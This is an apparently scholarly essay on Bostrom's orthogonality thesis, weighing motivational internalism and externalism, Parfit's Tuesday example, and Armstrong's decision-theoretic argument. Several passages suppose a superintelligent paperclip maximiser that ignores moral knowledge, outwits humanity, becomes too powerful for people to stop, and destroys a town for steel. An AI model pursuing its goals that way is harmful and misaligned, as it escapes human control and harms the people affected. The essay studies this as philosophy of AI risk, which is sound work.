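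Williams's claim matters less to the orthogonality thesis than one might expect. If he is right, a machine that cares only about paperclips has no reason to spare people unless doing so helps it make more paperclips. Even if he is wrong, the machine may have an excellent reason to spare them and still ignore it.

### Smith's three claims

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith organised the debate around three claims, each of which seems plausible:

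- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Anyone who makes a moral judgement is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to act on it.
- Beliefs never motivate without a separate desire.

Suppose Priya judges that she ought to give to famine relief. If her judgement is a belief, and beliefs motivate only together with a separate desire, then she could make that judgement without having any such desire. She would then be completely unmoved, which the second claim rules out. So the three claims can't all be true, although any two of them can.

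Non-cognitivists give up the claim that moral judgements are beliefs. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, for example, think that Priya's judgement is more like a desire or a plan, which would explain why it moves her. In *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011) trace this line of argument to Hume's writing but add that scholars dispute whether it was his own. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 21% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards non-cognitivism and 69% towards cognitivism.

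Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink, all moral realists, hold this view. On their account, Priya has a true belief about what she ought to do, but whether it moves her depends on what she wants.

Nagel and McDowell instead give up the Humean theory of motivation. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, puts the defenders of besires in the same group. Russ Shafer-Landau gives up two of the claims. He thinks a moral belief can move someone without a desire, but doesn't always do so, because exhaustion, serious depression or an overwhelming contrary impulse can prevent it.

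Smith tries to keep all three claims by refining them. When Priya judges that giving is right, he says, she believes that she would want herself to give if she were fully rational. If she is rational, this belief will lead her to want to give. If it doesn't, she is failing by her own standards. Belief and desire remain separate, because an irrational person can have one without the other. But the judgement now necessarily motivates only people who are rational in this sense.

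The choice between these views matters for Bostrom's thesis. If non-cognitivists are right, learning more facts won't by itself give a machine moral judgements, because those judgements consist partly of attitudes it may not have. If externalists are right, a machine can learn the moral truth and ignore it. Learning what is right could turn a machine away from making paperclips only if beliefs can motivate by themselves, or at least require a rational agent to have certain desires.

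### The amoralist

Brink made the amoralist central to the case for externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). We seem able to imagine an amoralist, someone who sees clearly that an act is wrong and doesn't care. Philosophers have also long taken seriously the sceptic who grants that an act is right and asks why he should do it, and externalists say that internalists can't make sense of him. This second argument seems weaker, because a man can feel moved to do his duty and still ask whether he has good reason to do it.

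R. M. Hare replied in the 1950s that amoralists use moral words only in inverted commas. When an amoralist says that stealing is "wrong", he means that other people call it wrong. This is plausible for an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge that he knows what he did was wrong.

The claim that an amoralist is only reporting what other people think is less plausible when she disagrees with everybody around her. Suppose a woman works out, against the opinion of her whole town, that eating meat is wrong. She publishes the argument and answers objections to it, but goes on eating steak without guilt. She can't be reporting what her neighbours think. An internalist might say she is reporting what people would think if they took morality seriously and reasoned well, but then it is hard to see what she has failed to understand.

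Smith says that the amoralist lacks the concept of wrongness. He compares her to a person blind from birth who has a device that lets her apply colour words correctly. We may well hesitate to say that the blind woman has the concept of red, so Smith can fairly reply that using a word reliably doesn't prove mastery of the concept. But the blind woman could still know which tomatoes are ripe, and an amoralist who lacked the concept of wrongness in Smith's sense could still know, in every way that helps with prediction and planning, which acts are wrong.

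Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, suggests that amoralists seem odd because we expect people who bother to make moral judgements to care about morality. The oddness should disappear once we have another explanation of why someone makes them. A bored professor who teaches ethics for the salary, for example, doesn't seem impossible. Svavarsdóttir also argues that the burden of proof is on internalists. When someone appears to make a moral judgement and shows no sign of being moved, one possible explanation is that the person sincerely makes the judgement but isn't motivated by it. Internalists rule this out in advance, so they should have to say why.

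Philosophers' intuitions about amoralists may reflect their theories. Shaun Nichols therefore asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, and most said a psychopath could understand moral requirements while having no motivation to follow them. Jesse Prinz cites a study that supports the opposite view. It describes a man who smokes marijuana without guilt and doesn't mind others smoking it, but says it is wrong. Another smoker feels guilty and disapproves of people who smoke, but says there is nothing wrong with it. Most respondents thought the guilty smoker really believed smoking marijuana was wrong and the other didn't.

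The two results may not conflict. The guiltless smoker's words are the only sign that he has a moral opinion, and he could easily be repeating something he has heard. Ragnar Francén has defended another possibility, that people have different concepts of moral judgement and that internalists and externalists are each right about their own.

### Smith's charge of fetishism

Internalists, for their part, argue from what happens when people change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jones, who joins protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. If Jones is a good and strong-willed person, we would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this easily, because they hold that the motive comes with the judgement.

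Externalists need some standing desire to connect Jones's new judgement to her new behaviour. Smith argued that it could only be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. She would then want to help a friend only because helping was right. Smith thinks that good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. He calls caring directly only about doing what is right "a fetish or moral vice".

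David Copp replied that a good person can want to do what is right and also love her children for their own sake. Alternatively, she may be disposed to want whatever she comes to believe is right, without having any general desire to do the right thing.

Svavarsdóttir defends a desire to be moral that is close to the one Smith rejects. She thinks it includes wanting to be honest, fair, kind and so on. It helps a person who judges that she ought to do something come to want to do it, and the new desire may then last without its help. A woman might start visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she should, and later go because she has grown fond of him, without having to think about her duty each time.

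These replies seem to succeed. If Jones changes her mind about a hard question after hours of argument, we would hope that she wants to get it right, and it would be strange to call that a vice. Even if Smith's argument worked, it would do little damage to the orthogonality thesis, because it is about what best explains the behaviour of good and strong-willed people, and nobody claims that the paperclip maximiser is good.

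Externalists still have to explain why moral judgements move most people so reliably. Brink answers that the desires involved may be contingent yet deep in human nature. If most people feel sympathy, as Hume thought, then most will have some desire to do what they think morality requires. Railton adds that people generally want to be able to justify their conduct from a more impartial standpoint. Both explanations depend on facts about human beings, so neither gives any reason to expect moral judgements to move a machine.

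### Brain damage and psychopathy

In a 2003 paper, Adina Roskies looked for real amoralists among patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. These patients do normally on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning. When asked about moral questions, they reason as well as other people and reach similar conclusions, but they often fail to act on those conclusions. They also lack the slight increase in sweating that most people show in response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies took as evidence that they have no motivation. She called them a "walking counterexample" to internalism.

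Among her critics, Michael Cholbi doubted that these patients have moral beliefs, and Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggested that they use moral words only in inverted commas. Kennett and Fine also argued that the patients are motivated when they make moral judgements.

The sweating test is weak evidence, since many people pay their taxes out of duty without sweating. The age at injury also complicates the evidence. People injured early in life can become violent, while people injured as adults generally don't. The adults may be restrained by moral judgements that still move them a little, or just by good habits. Roskies later called the evidence inconclusive because nobody had yet carried out the best-designed tests.

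Externalists also point to psychopaths, who are notorious for knowing the rules and not caring about them. Kennett and Fine reply that psychopaths' moral judgements are too inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. Some research suggests that psychopaths are worse than other people at distinguishing moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work. If they don't understand what makes moral offences different, they are not counterexamples to internalism.

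Both sides can claim the same patients because they disagree about what counts as making a moral judgement. An internalist will conclude that an unmoved patient hasn't made one, while an externalist will conclude that he has. Antti Kauppinen has raised this worry about using empirical evidence to settle the dispute, and it is hard to see how a brain scan could answer it. Researchers would need a test for moral judgement that didn't depend on whether such judgements must motivate people.

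Prinz thinks that a broader range of evidence favours internalism. People enter emotional states when they make moral judgements, and researchers have found that making people feel disgusted leads them to judge wrongdoing more harshly. He concludes that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes, which motivate people to act. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these findings also fit the view that emotions usually accompany moral judgements without being part of them. People care a great deal about morality, so it would be surprising if they felt nothing when they thought about it.

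Neuroscience has not confirmed the Humean theory either. Timothy Schroeder, Roskies and Nichols argued in 2010 that beliefs don't seem to control moral behaviour independently of desire. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, replies that this kind of research shows at most that desires come before normal action, which many opponents of Hume accept. To support Hume against them, researchers would also have to show that the desires come before the moral beliefs.

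None of these people is much like a paperclip maximiser. Patients with frontal damage often have trouble with non-moral parts of life too, so they may not be good at getting what they want. Psychopaths may not fully understand morality. No undisputed human example combines excellent moral knowledge and excellent planning with no moral motivation. This is a reason not to rely on clinical cases to support the orthogonality thesis, but it gives us little reason to reject the thesis, because we can learn little about every possible mind from how human brains fail.

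### Conditional and defeasible internalism

Most internalists have responded to these cases by weakening their claim. Nearly all now hold that moral motivation is defeasible, meaning that other things can outweigh it or prevent it from having any effect. Many also accept what Björklund and colleagues call conditional internalism, the view that a person who judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it if she meets some condition C.

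Philosophers have proposed three main candidates for C. Some say C is being psychologically normal, which allows for people who lose motivation through depression or exhaustion. Cholbi thinks this concedes too much, because he doubts that depressed people lose their moral motivation. Smith says C is being practically rational. McDowell and others say it is being morally perceptive, like the guest who sees that a shy person needs company.

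It is difficult to choose a condition that rules out the awkward cases without making the claim empty. Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then it is trivial that practically rational people want to do what they judge best. Smith can say more than this, because he has an account of what moral judgements are about. Psychological normality raises a different problem for non-humans, since an alien or a machine might be normal for its kind and have no moral motivation at all.

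Even people who meet these conditions may lose their motivation. A woman might spend 20 years helping the poor and then decide that she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to carry on, but she no longer feels any inclination to. She isn't depressed and she isn't confused about what "ought" means. Cases like hers have led some philosophers to deferred internalism, which requires only that some suitably related moral judgements come with motivation. These judgements might be her own earlier ones or those of other people in her community.

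The community version of internalism would not constrain a superintelligence. Suppose a machine learned the word "wrong" from human beings, who are usually reluctant to do what they call wrong. If learning the word this way is enough to connect the machine's judgements to theirs, it could make genuine moral judgements without ever being moved by them.

Jon Tresan, who has defended a community version of internalism, also pointed out an ambiguity in what internalists mean by "necessarily". Planets necessarily orbit stars, but only because astronomers wouldn't call something a planet if it didn't. Nothing in the object's own nature makes it orbit. In the same way, Tresan suggests, a belief may count as a moral judgement only if motivation accompanies it, even though the belief itself is no more able to motivate than any other. He thinks the usual intuitions about amoralists support no stronger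 claim.

If Tresan is right, internalism could be true and still have no bearing on what a machine will do. Even if moral judgements always come with motivation, it doesn't follow that making one will cause the machine to be motivated, just as calling a rock a planet won't keep it in orbit. If the machine were unmoved, its beliefs about what is right wouldn't qualify as moral judgements. Dung gives the same answer to the internalist who hopes for a moral superintelligence.

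The same point applies to other internalist theories. When internalists say that an amoralist is insincere, lacks the concept of moral rightness, or uses "right" only to report what others call right, they defend internalism by changing how they describe him, without claiming that he would behave any better.

### Which views threaten the thesis

To refute the orthogonality thesis, an internalist would have to show that moral knowledge motivates any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever it wanted beforehand. J. L. Mackie found such a view in Plato. On Mackie's reading, anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it despite any contrary inclination, which is why Plato thought he could trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. Mackie agreed that objective values would need this "to-be-pursuedness" built in. He thought nothing so strange existed, and concluded that ordinary moral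 judgements are beliefs that are all false.

Contemporary realists mostly reject Mackie's account of what moral truths would have to be like. Dung reports that 65.35% of metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured moral realism, 25.88% anti-realism and 41.18% internalism. Metaethicists lean slightly towards externalism, but philosophers as a whole lean slightly towards internalism, by 41% to 39%.

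These totals don't show how many metaethicists are both realists and internalists, and the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. The earlier estimate of 27% assumed that the two views are unrelated, but in the 2009 survey realists were somewhat more likely to be externalists, with a correlation of 0.19 in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*. If metaethicists in 2020 showed the same pattern, the figure would be about 22%. This is a rough estimate, because the correlation comes from an earlier survey and isn't specific to metaethicists. The 22% also includes realists who accept only a conditional or defeasible form of internalism, so the share whose views threaten the orthogonality thesis must be smaller.

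An externalist realist can easily accept the thesis. The table below assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn whatever moral truths there are.

| Combination of views | Who holds it | What it means for the orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and externalism, with the Humean theory | Railton, Brink | Leaves it alone. The agent can know what is right and not care. |
| Realism and externalism, without the Humean theory | Shafer-Landau | Leaves it alone. Moral beliefs can move an agent by themselves but need not. |
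| Realism, with internalism only as a rule about what counts as a moral judgement | Open to any realist who accepts Tresan's suggestion | Leaves it alone. An unmoved agent has the same knowledge under another name. |
| Realism and conditional internalism | Smith, McDowell | Threatens it only if great intelligence guarantees that the agent is practically rational or morally perceptive in the required sense. |
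| Realism and unconditional internalism, where the belief itself produces a motive that other goals can outweigh | Those who think moral belief alone always motivates | Threatens it in part. The agent could not want only paperclips, but it might still choose them over people. |
| Realism, where moral knowledge overrides every other motive | Plato, as Mackie reads him | Refutes it for any goal that conflicts with morality. |
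| Non-cognitivism and internalism | Blackburn, Gibbard | Leaves it alone. Moral judgements express attitudes that the agent may lack. |
| Error theory, on which all moral judgements are false | Mackie | Leaves it alone. There are no moral truths to learn. |

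## Bostrom's case that the thesis survives if Hume is wrong

If the orthogonality thesis depended on the Humean theory of motivation, it would be only as secure as that theory, which philosophers still dispute. Bostrom therefore claims that the thesis can draw support from Hume but "does not presuppose it". Suppose Hume was wrong, and the belief that killing is wrong can move an agent without any help from a desire. Bostrom describes three ways in which a superintelligence might still pursue paperclips:

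- It has a desire for paperclips strong enough to override anything its moral beliefs move it to do.
- It becomes extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of the kind that motivate by themselves.
- Its mind is so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

If a superintelligence had a desire that overrode its moral motive, premise 4 of the argument from moral knowledge would be false. Premise 2 would be false if the superintelligence never acquired moral beliefs, or had no beliefs at all. Any of these possibilities would defeat the argument, but Bostrom covers all three in a single paragraph and offers little support for any of them.

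### A desire that outweighs morality

Even internalists accept that a stronger desire can override a moral motive, as when a gambler leaves his sick daughter to go to the casino. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis would hold if any agent, however intelligent, could have a desire that strong for any course of action.

One reader called this splitting hairs in the discussion of *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's work. Danaher had praised Bostrom for not relying on Hume, but the reader thought Bostrom was relying on him anyway. The reader argued that we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives. If a desire could overwhelm the motivating beliefs, then those beliefs motivate only weakly, and Hume's theory is "close enough to true that it doesn't matter".

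This confuses what is possible with what is usual. Suppose that believing an act is wrong always gives an agent a motive of strength 10 against it, and that human desires rarely exceed 8. Moral beliefs would then nearly always outweigh desires in human beings, and Hume would be badly wrong about them. But a machine whose desire for paperclips had a strength of 50 would still make paperclips, even if it believed that doing so was wrong. Bostrom only needs such a machine to be possible, so he can accept that moral beliefs are very powerful in everyone who has ever lived.

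Danaher raises a better objection in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*. He expects a staunch moral realist to answer that moral beliefs, because they give decisive reasons, would overwhelm any other final goal. But a decisive reason can settle what someone should do without settling what he does. Plenty of smokers think they have a decisive reason to stop and still smoke. The realist would have to claim that no possible agent could want anything more than it wanted to do right, and few philosophers have claimed that.

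Even if Bostrom's reply works, it doesn't establish the whole thesis. A machine with a weak moral motive and an overwhelming desire for paperclips has two final goals, and the moral one would affect its choices when paperclips were not at stake. If two factory sites were equally good for making paperclips and one had a town on it, the machine would build on the other, though it would later destroy the town for its steel. The reply therefore shows only that such a machine could behave almost as if it wanted nothing but paperclips. That is enough to support Bostrom's worries about safety, but it falls short of the thesis's claim about "more or less any final goal".

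Bostrom also assumes that a very intelligent agent could have the overriding desire. A skeptic could object that a drug addict who became a genius might well lose his craving. The example proves little about all possible minds, but the doubt is fair, because Bostrom's reply shows only that moral beliefs need not stop an agent that has such a desire. He would need a separate argument to show that a very intelligent agent could have it.

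### Intelligence without moral beliefs

Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might never acquire the relevant beliefs seems odd at first, because an agent can't plan well if it is wrong about the world. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher wondered what kind of intelligence would not involve accurate beliefs.

By 2014 Danaher was more sympathetic to Bostrom's suggestion. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* compares it with an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who holds that natural selection does not guarantee true beliefs, because it favours whatever helps creatures survive. A hiker who thinks that all red mushrooms are cursed will avoid the poisonous ones as reliably as a botanist. Perhaps a machine could likewise achieve its goals with false beliefs. Danaher notes that many philosophers reject Plantinga's argument, and that AI developers will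 presumably want their systems to have true beliefs. But he also sees that Bostrom needs to show much less than Plantinga, since the machine could be right about steel, markets and human psychology and lack only moral beliefs.

The opposing view is that good general reasoning brings good moral reasoning with it. In support, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because the scientists had reasons to object other than skill at ethics. They had grown up with ordinary human sympathies, and the Nazis persecuted many of them.

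Bostrom writes only that the thesis could be true "if" high intelligence doesn't bring beliefs that motivate without a separate desire, so he doesn't assume what he needs to show. But this conditional doesn't answer a realist who thinks that moral truths can be learned like any others. Bostrom would have to explain why a mind that could master physics might miss them. That is harder to do given his 2003 remark that a superintelligence would do ethics better than humans.

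The best explanation for how an intelligent machine could fail to know moral truths is probably lack of interest. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that an agent need not value knowledge for its own sake. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to learn metallurgy, but if ethics would not help it make paperclips, it has no reason to study ethics and could remain ignorant of it, as a brilliant engineer may remain ignorant of medieval poetry. This explanation works only if the machine can't come across moral truths while learning something it needs, such as how people behave.

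The reader who accused Bostrom of splitting hairs thought this reply was also compatible with Hume, arguing that Hume meant more or less the same thing by separating the thoughts that predict events from the thoughts that motivate. This separation is close to Hume's view, but McDowell would reject it, and Bostrom need not insist that it holds for human beings.

Danaher suggests a different defence in his 2012 review. If nihilism is true, and careful thinkers come to see that every goal is open to question, a superintelligence would learn that no goal is rationally required, and accurate beliefs would not rule out the goal of making paperclips. He calls the result only "a kind of" orthogonality, because a nihilist might have no ultimate goal at all. The bigger problem is that nihilism is at least as controversial as Hume's theory, so Bostrom would gain little by relying on it instead.

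### A mind with no beliefs or desires

Bostrom's alien mind is the hardest of his suggestions to assess. He calls it an "optimization process", which is anything that reliably steers the world towards a result, however it works inside. A chess program is a simple example. It compares millions of positions and picks a strong move. We can explain its choice without deciding whether it believes its queen is in danger. If a superintelligence were like that, a theory about which beliefs motivate action would not apply to it.

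But it's doubtful that something could outwit humanity without anything like beliefs. It would have to track where people are, what they know and what they will do next, and change its plans when it got these things wrong. Many philosophers would call that believing. It's also hard to see how it could pursue a final goal without desires. On Smith's account, having a goal is the same thing as having a desire, however little the machine resembles a person.

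Bostrom could answer that he excludes only "clear functional analogues" of human beliefs and desires, and that a machine might lack much of what comes with ours, such as disappointment. This makes his suggestion easier to believe but less useful to his argument, because if the machine has states that function as beliefs, a realist will ask why some of them could not be moral beliefs. In his 2014 review, Danaher similarly finds a mind without such analogues hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what counts as one.

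Danaher's complaint in the 2012 review is more serious. Bostrom had written that his suggestion would work if engineers could build such a system to be "motivated to pursue any given final goal". Danaher replies that this condition does little more than restate the orthogonality thesis, and he seems to be right. An alien mind with no moral beliefs would escape the argument from moral knowledge, but it might still be able to pursue only one goal.

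### Parfit's man and the word "intelligence"

Bostrom also has to answer philosophers who think some goals are irrational in themselves. His main example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anybody. Yet on Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no theory about Tuesdays that would explain this preference.

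Parfit thought a man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would be irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether he would be, because the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, and the man could still have plenty of it. He might predict exactly how much a tooth extraction would hurt, book it for a Tuesday without anaesthetic, and negotiate a low price.

This lets Bostrom avoid defending Hume's remark about the scratched finger. He can allow that the preference is irrational but say that someone with it might still be very good at destroying the world. *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis by Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, likewise describes the thesis as a narrower analogue of Hume's claim that uses "normatively thinner concepts". Armstrong thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be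 better. That word would make the thesis sound much less surprising, since people don't expect efficient things to be kind.

In his 2012 review, Danaher called Bostrom's reply "a dubious definitional game". He argued that if Parfit's example works, it is because people very skilled at prediction and planning could not remain indifferent to their future Tuesdays. In that case, thin intelligence would lead to thick rationality, and Bostrom could not separate the two by definition.

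Danaher doesn't explain in detail how planning would cure the man, but an example gives his suspicion some support. Suppose that on Monday the man pays £1 to exchange a mild headache on Wednesday for an hour of agony on Tuesday afternoon. On Tuesday morning he cares about that afternoon as anyone would, and he pays £100 to change back. He now faces the same headache he started with and is £101 poorer, which a good planner would have foreseen.

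But foreseeing it would not make him care on Monday about Tuesday's pain. It might only lead him to sign a contract on Monday that he couldn't cancel on Tuesday. His problem also comes from wanting different things on different days, whereas a paperclip maximiser always wants paperclips. So even if Danaher is right about the man, the objection doesn't extend to a machine whose goals are strange but consistent.

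Parfit's man doesn't want to suffer as little as possible over his whole life. If he did, a critic could rightly call him a terrible planner, because he would keep arranging agonies for himself. His neglect of Tuesdays would then be a mistake about means, and Bostrom would count it against his intelligence.

Bostrom treats moral facts in the same way. Suppose objective moral facts exist, every fully rational agent would understand them, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. He argues that the thesis could still be true if an agent could be flawless at means-ends reasoning while lacking some other faculty that full rationality or moral understanding requires. A television producer who found nothing funny might still learn to pick jokes that made audiences laugh. Similarly, a machine might work out what people will condemn without having the faculty that would make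 it care.

Bostrom adds in brackets that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain. This seems to be a mistake, or at least a concession. If some goals were compatible with great intelligence only because the agent planned badly in certain areas, those goals would be incompatible with the highest level of intelligence. He would have to treat them as exceptions, and he needs no such exception for the goal of making paperclips.

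### Predicting people without learning what is right

Someone who believes in moral facts that motivate by themselves can argue that a dangerous machine would need to understand those facts. People would fight hard against being turned into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict their behaviour. Because that behaviour depends on morality, the machine could not predict it well without learning moral truths. Once it had learned them, it would be moved to act on them and would change its plans. If this is right, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty, because no possible agent would combine very high intelligence with a goal that requires it to harm people.

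The argument allows some exceptions. A machine would not need to predict people if the harm was too small for them to notice or too remote for them to discover in time, or if the machine was so powerful that nothing they did could affect its plans. Bostrom worries about the last case. But a defender of the argument can reply that the machine would first have to become that powerful while people could still stop it, and would learn about morality while doing so.

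The weak point is the claim that predicting people requires knowing the moral truth. People's actions depend on what they think is right, and they are often wrong. Knowing that a slave owner in 1800 thought slavery was permissible helps us predict how he would treat a runaway, but sharing his opinion or knowing that he was mistaken does not. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community will refuse to eat without believing that any of them are unclean. Similarly, a machine could have a complete and accurate theory of human moral opinions without having any of its own.

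A realist might answer that moral truths explain some of those opinions. Perhaps people turned against slavery partly because it was wrong, and a machine that didn't know this would be slower to predict abolition. But it could presumably make the same prediction from the suffering and resentment that slavery caused. The realist would have to show that wrongness explains something these facts don't, and that learning about it as part of a theory of history would motivate the machine. Knowledge that is only implicit in the machine's predictions might not count as the full understanding that is supposed to motivate.

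Another answer comes from *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which distinguishes two forms of the thesis. On the strong form, more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak form, they need only be compatible in some environment. A paperclip maximiser on a planet without people would never have to predict anyone, so the argument does not affect the weak form. But the weak form would be little use to Bostrom, who is worried about machines that share a planet with us. He does better to rely on the difference between knowing what people think is right and knowing what is right.

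### The charge of triviality

A different objection is that Bostrom's thin definition makes the thesis seem obvious, since "intelligence" then just means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that classical decision theory assumes the separation of intelligence and goals from the start, because it describes what an agent knows and what it values with independent variables. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* responds to Nora Belrose, who called the thesis trivial, false or meaningless.

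The definition doesn't make the thesis true, however, because two qualities can be defined separately and still be impossible to combine in certain amounts. We can define a person's weight without mentioning how much she can lift, but nobody who weighs 30 kilograms can lift 250. Similarly, any mind able to plan at a superhuman level might have to be built in a way that gave it some concern for others. The thin definition doesn't rule this out, and if it were so, the thesis would be false.

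Yudkowsky describes the thesis as "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". An agent with a long-term goal has to work out how to keep wanting it, and what kind of successor would want it too. He writes that the thesis would be contradicted if these problems were especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life.

People have also denied the thesis. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* gives the example of Yudkowsky himself, who once argued for building a superintelligence because it could discover the meaning of life and achieve it, but later changed his mind. One commenter doubts that this argument conflicts with the thesis, since Yudkowsky had already allowed for machines with different goals. But Yudkowsky evidently expected a very intelligent machine to end up with a goal worth having, and the thesis gives a reason not to expect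 that.

The charge is more persuasive against the alien mind. If any process that reliably gets results counts as intelligent, and whatever results it gets count as its goal, it is hard to describe a discovery that would refute Bostrom. He is better off with his definition in terms of prediction and planning, which partly specifies how the agent works.

### The 2012 paper and the 2014 book

Bostrom rewrote the paper as a chapter of *Superintelligence*, changing the wording in several places. Danaher, who reviewed both versions, found little difference between the arguments.

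| Subject | 2012 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the thesis | Agents "can freely vary" in intelligence and goals; more or less any combination is possible | Keeps "more or less any" and drops "freely vary" |
| Limits on the thesis | "Weak constraints" | "Qualifications" |
| Hume and the three replies | In the main text | In an endnote |
| The alien mind | Would work if engineers could make it pursue any given goal | Omits this condition |
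| Parfit's man and moral facts | In the main text | In endnotes |
| A machine that cares only about pi | "Probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare | "Technically a lot easier" |

The passage on the alien mind no longer includes the sentence that Danaher had called a restatement of the thesis. Bostrom put nothing in its place, so the passage is less plainly circular, but it gives no more reason than before to think that such a mind could have any goal.

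*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) supports dropping the word "weak" and argues that Bostrom should have gone further. Its reasoning is that a mind with limited memory can't hold most possible goals and many others would undermine themselves, so these qualifications defeat the basic point. This is correct if we count goals. For any finite mind, infinitely many goals are too complicated to hold, and "more or less any" is a generous description of the rest. But this doesn't exclude the simple goals that worry Bostrom.

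In the book, Bostrom also adds that the thesis bears only a "superficial resemblance" to older philosophical positions, and that readers should find it more credible once they see how narrow it is. He is right that it is narrower than Hume's theory, but calling the resemblance superficial goes too far. His main reply to the argument from moral knowledge still depends on the claim that an agent's moral beliefs need not control what it does, which would follow from Hume's theory without further argument.

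Only the claim about pi became noticeably stronger. Bostrom supports it by arguing that a programmer could measure the number of digits calculated much more easily than human flourishing. This argument does not depend on whether Hume was right.

Danaher ended his second review by recommending that people act "as if" the thesis were true, although he was inclined to accept some version of the objection from motivating beliefs. He thought the objection too uncertain to rely on when a mistake could be catastrophic. This is sensible advice for anyone building a superintelligence, even if the thesis is probably false.

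## The argument from how agents can be built

Bostrom's replies about moral belief defend the thesis against an objection, but they give little reason to think the thesis is true. The best argument for it comes from computer science. Defenders of this argument set aside whether moral beliefs motivate action. They describe how a machine could choose its actions and point out that the description works for almost any goal.

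### One set of predictions, two goals

In standard decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) measures how much the agent wants that outcome. The agent multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results. Its knowledge goes into P and its goal goes into U, which the rule leaves unspecified.

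Suppose a machine runs a paperclip factory and has to decide how hot to run the furnace. It predicts the following:

| Option | What may happen | Probability | Paperclips (tonnes) | People made ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | The furnace holds | 90% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hot | The furnace leaks fumes and shuts down | 10% | 0 | 200 |
| Cool | The furnace holds | 100% | 600 | 0 |

If the machine's utility is the number of tonnes, the hot option scores 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and the cool option scores 600, so it runs the furnace hot. If its utility is minus the number of people made ill, the hot option scores 0.1 × −200 = −20 and the cool option scores 0, so it runs the furnace cool. The two versions make the same predictions, so they are equally good at predicting. A programmer could turn one into the other by changing the line that scores outcomes.

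The example also shows how a machine's goal can affect what it learns. The version that wants to avoid illness will choose the cool furnace however small the chance of a leak, so it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 20%. The version that wants paperclips should switch to the cool furnace if the chance rises above 40%, so it has a reason to inspect the pipes. Over the years it might learn more about furnaces than the other version. Some critics of the thesis think goals and knowledge are fundamentally connected in this way.

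In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong says the thesis would be trivially true of machines with a utility function that programmers write and can replace. But neural networks and human beings don't have a separate part that contains their goals, and nobody can change a person's goals by editing a line of code. Armstrong therefore looks for an argument that covers them too.

### From ideal agents to ones that could exist

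Armstrong defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that are too complicated to hold and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes and gives more weight to shorter programs. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. In theory, no other reward-seeking agent does better by more than a constant. The method works for any reward signal, and he thinks we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal.

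AIXI can't exist, because no computer could carry out the calculation. Armstrong therefore imagines giving an agent like AIXI a goal G and asking it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. If it succeeds, a highly intelligent agent with goal G could exist, even though the designer could not.

This doesn't quite prove the restricted thesis. The designer would find the best physically possible agent for making paperclips, but that agent might not be very good at making them. Someone who believes that any efficient mind must care about others would expect that.

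Armstrong replies that such a person has to believe there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm can have. It follows that a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to produce an algorithm with that goal, and so would a human society that tried for a million years. No training could produce one, and no environment could cause one to evolve. Armstrong also counts a society as a kind of algorithm, so a rich society highly motivated to achieve G would have to fail. He thinks this goes against everything we know about human nature.

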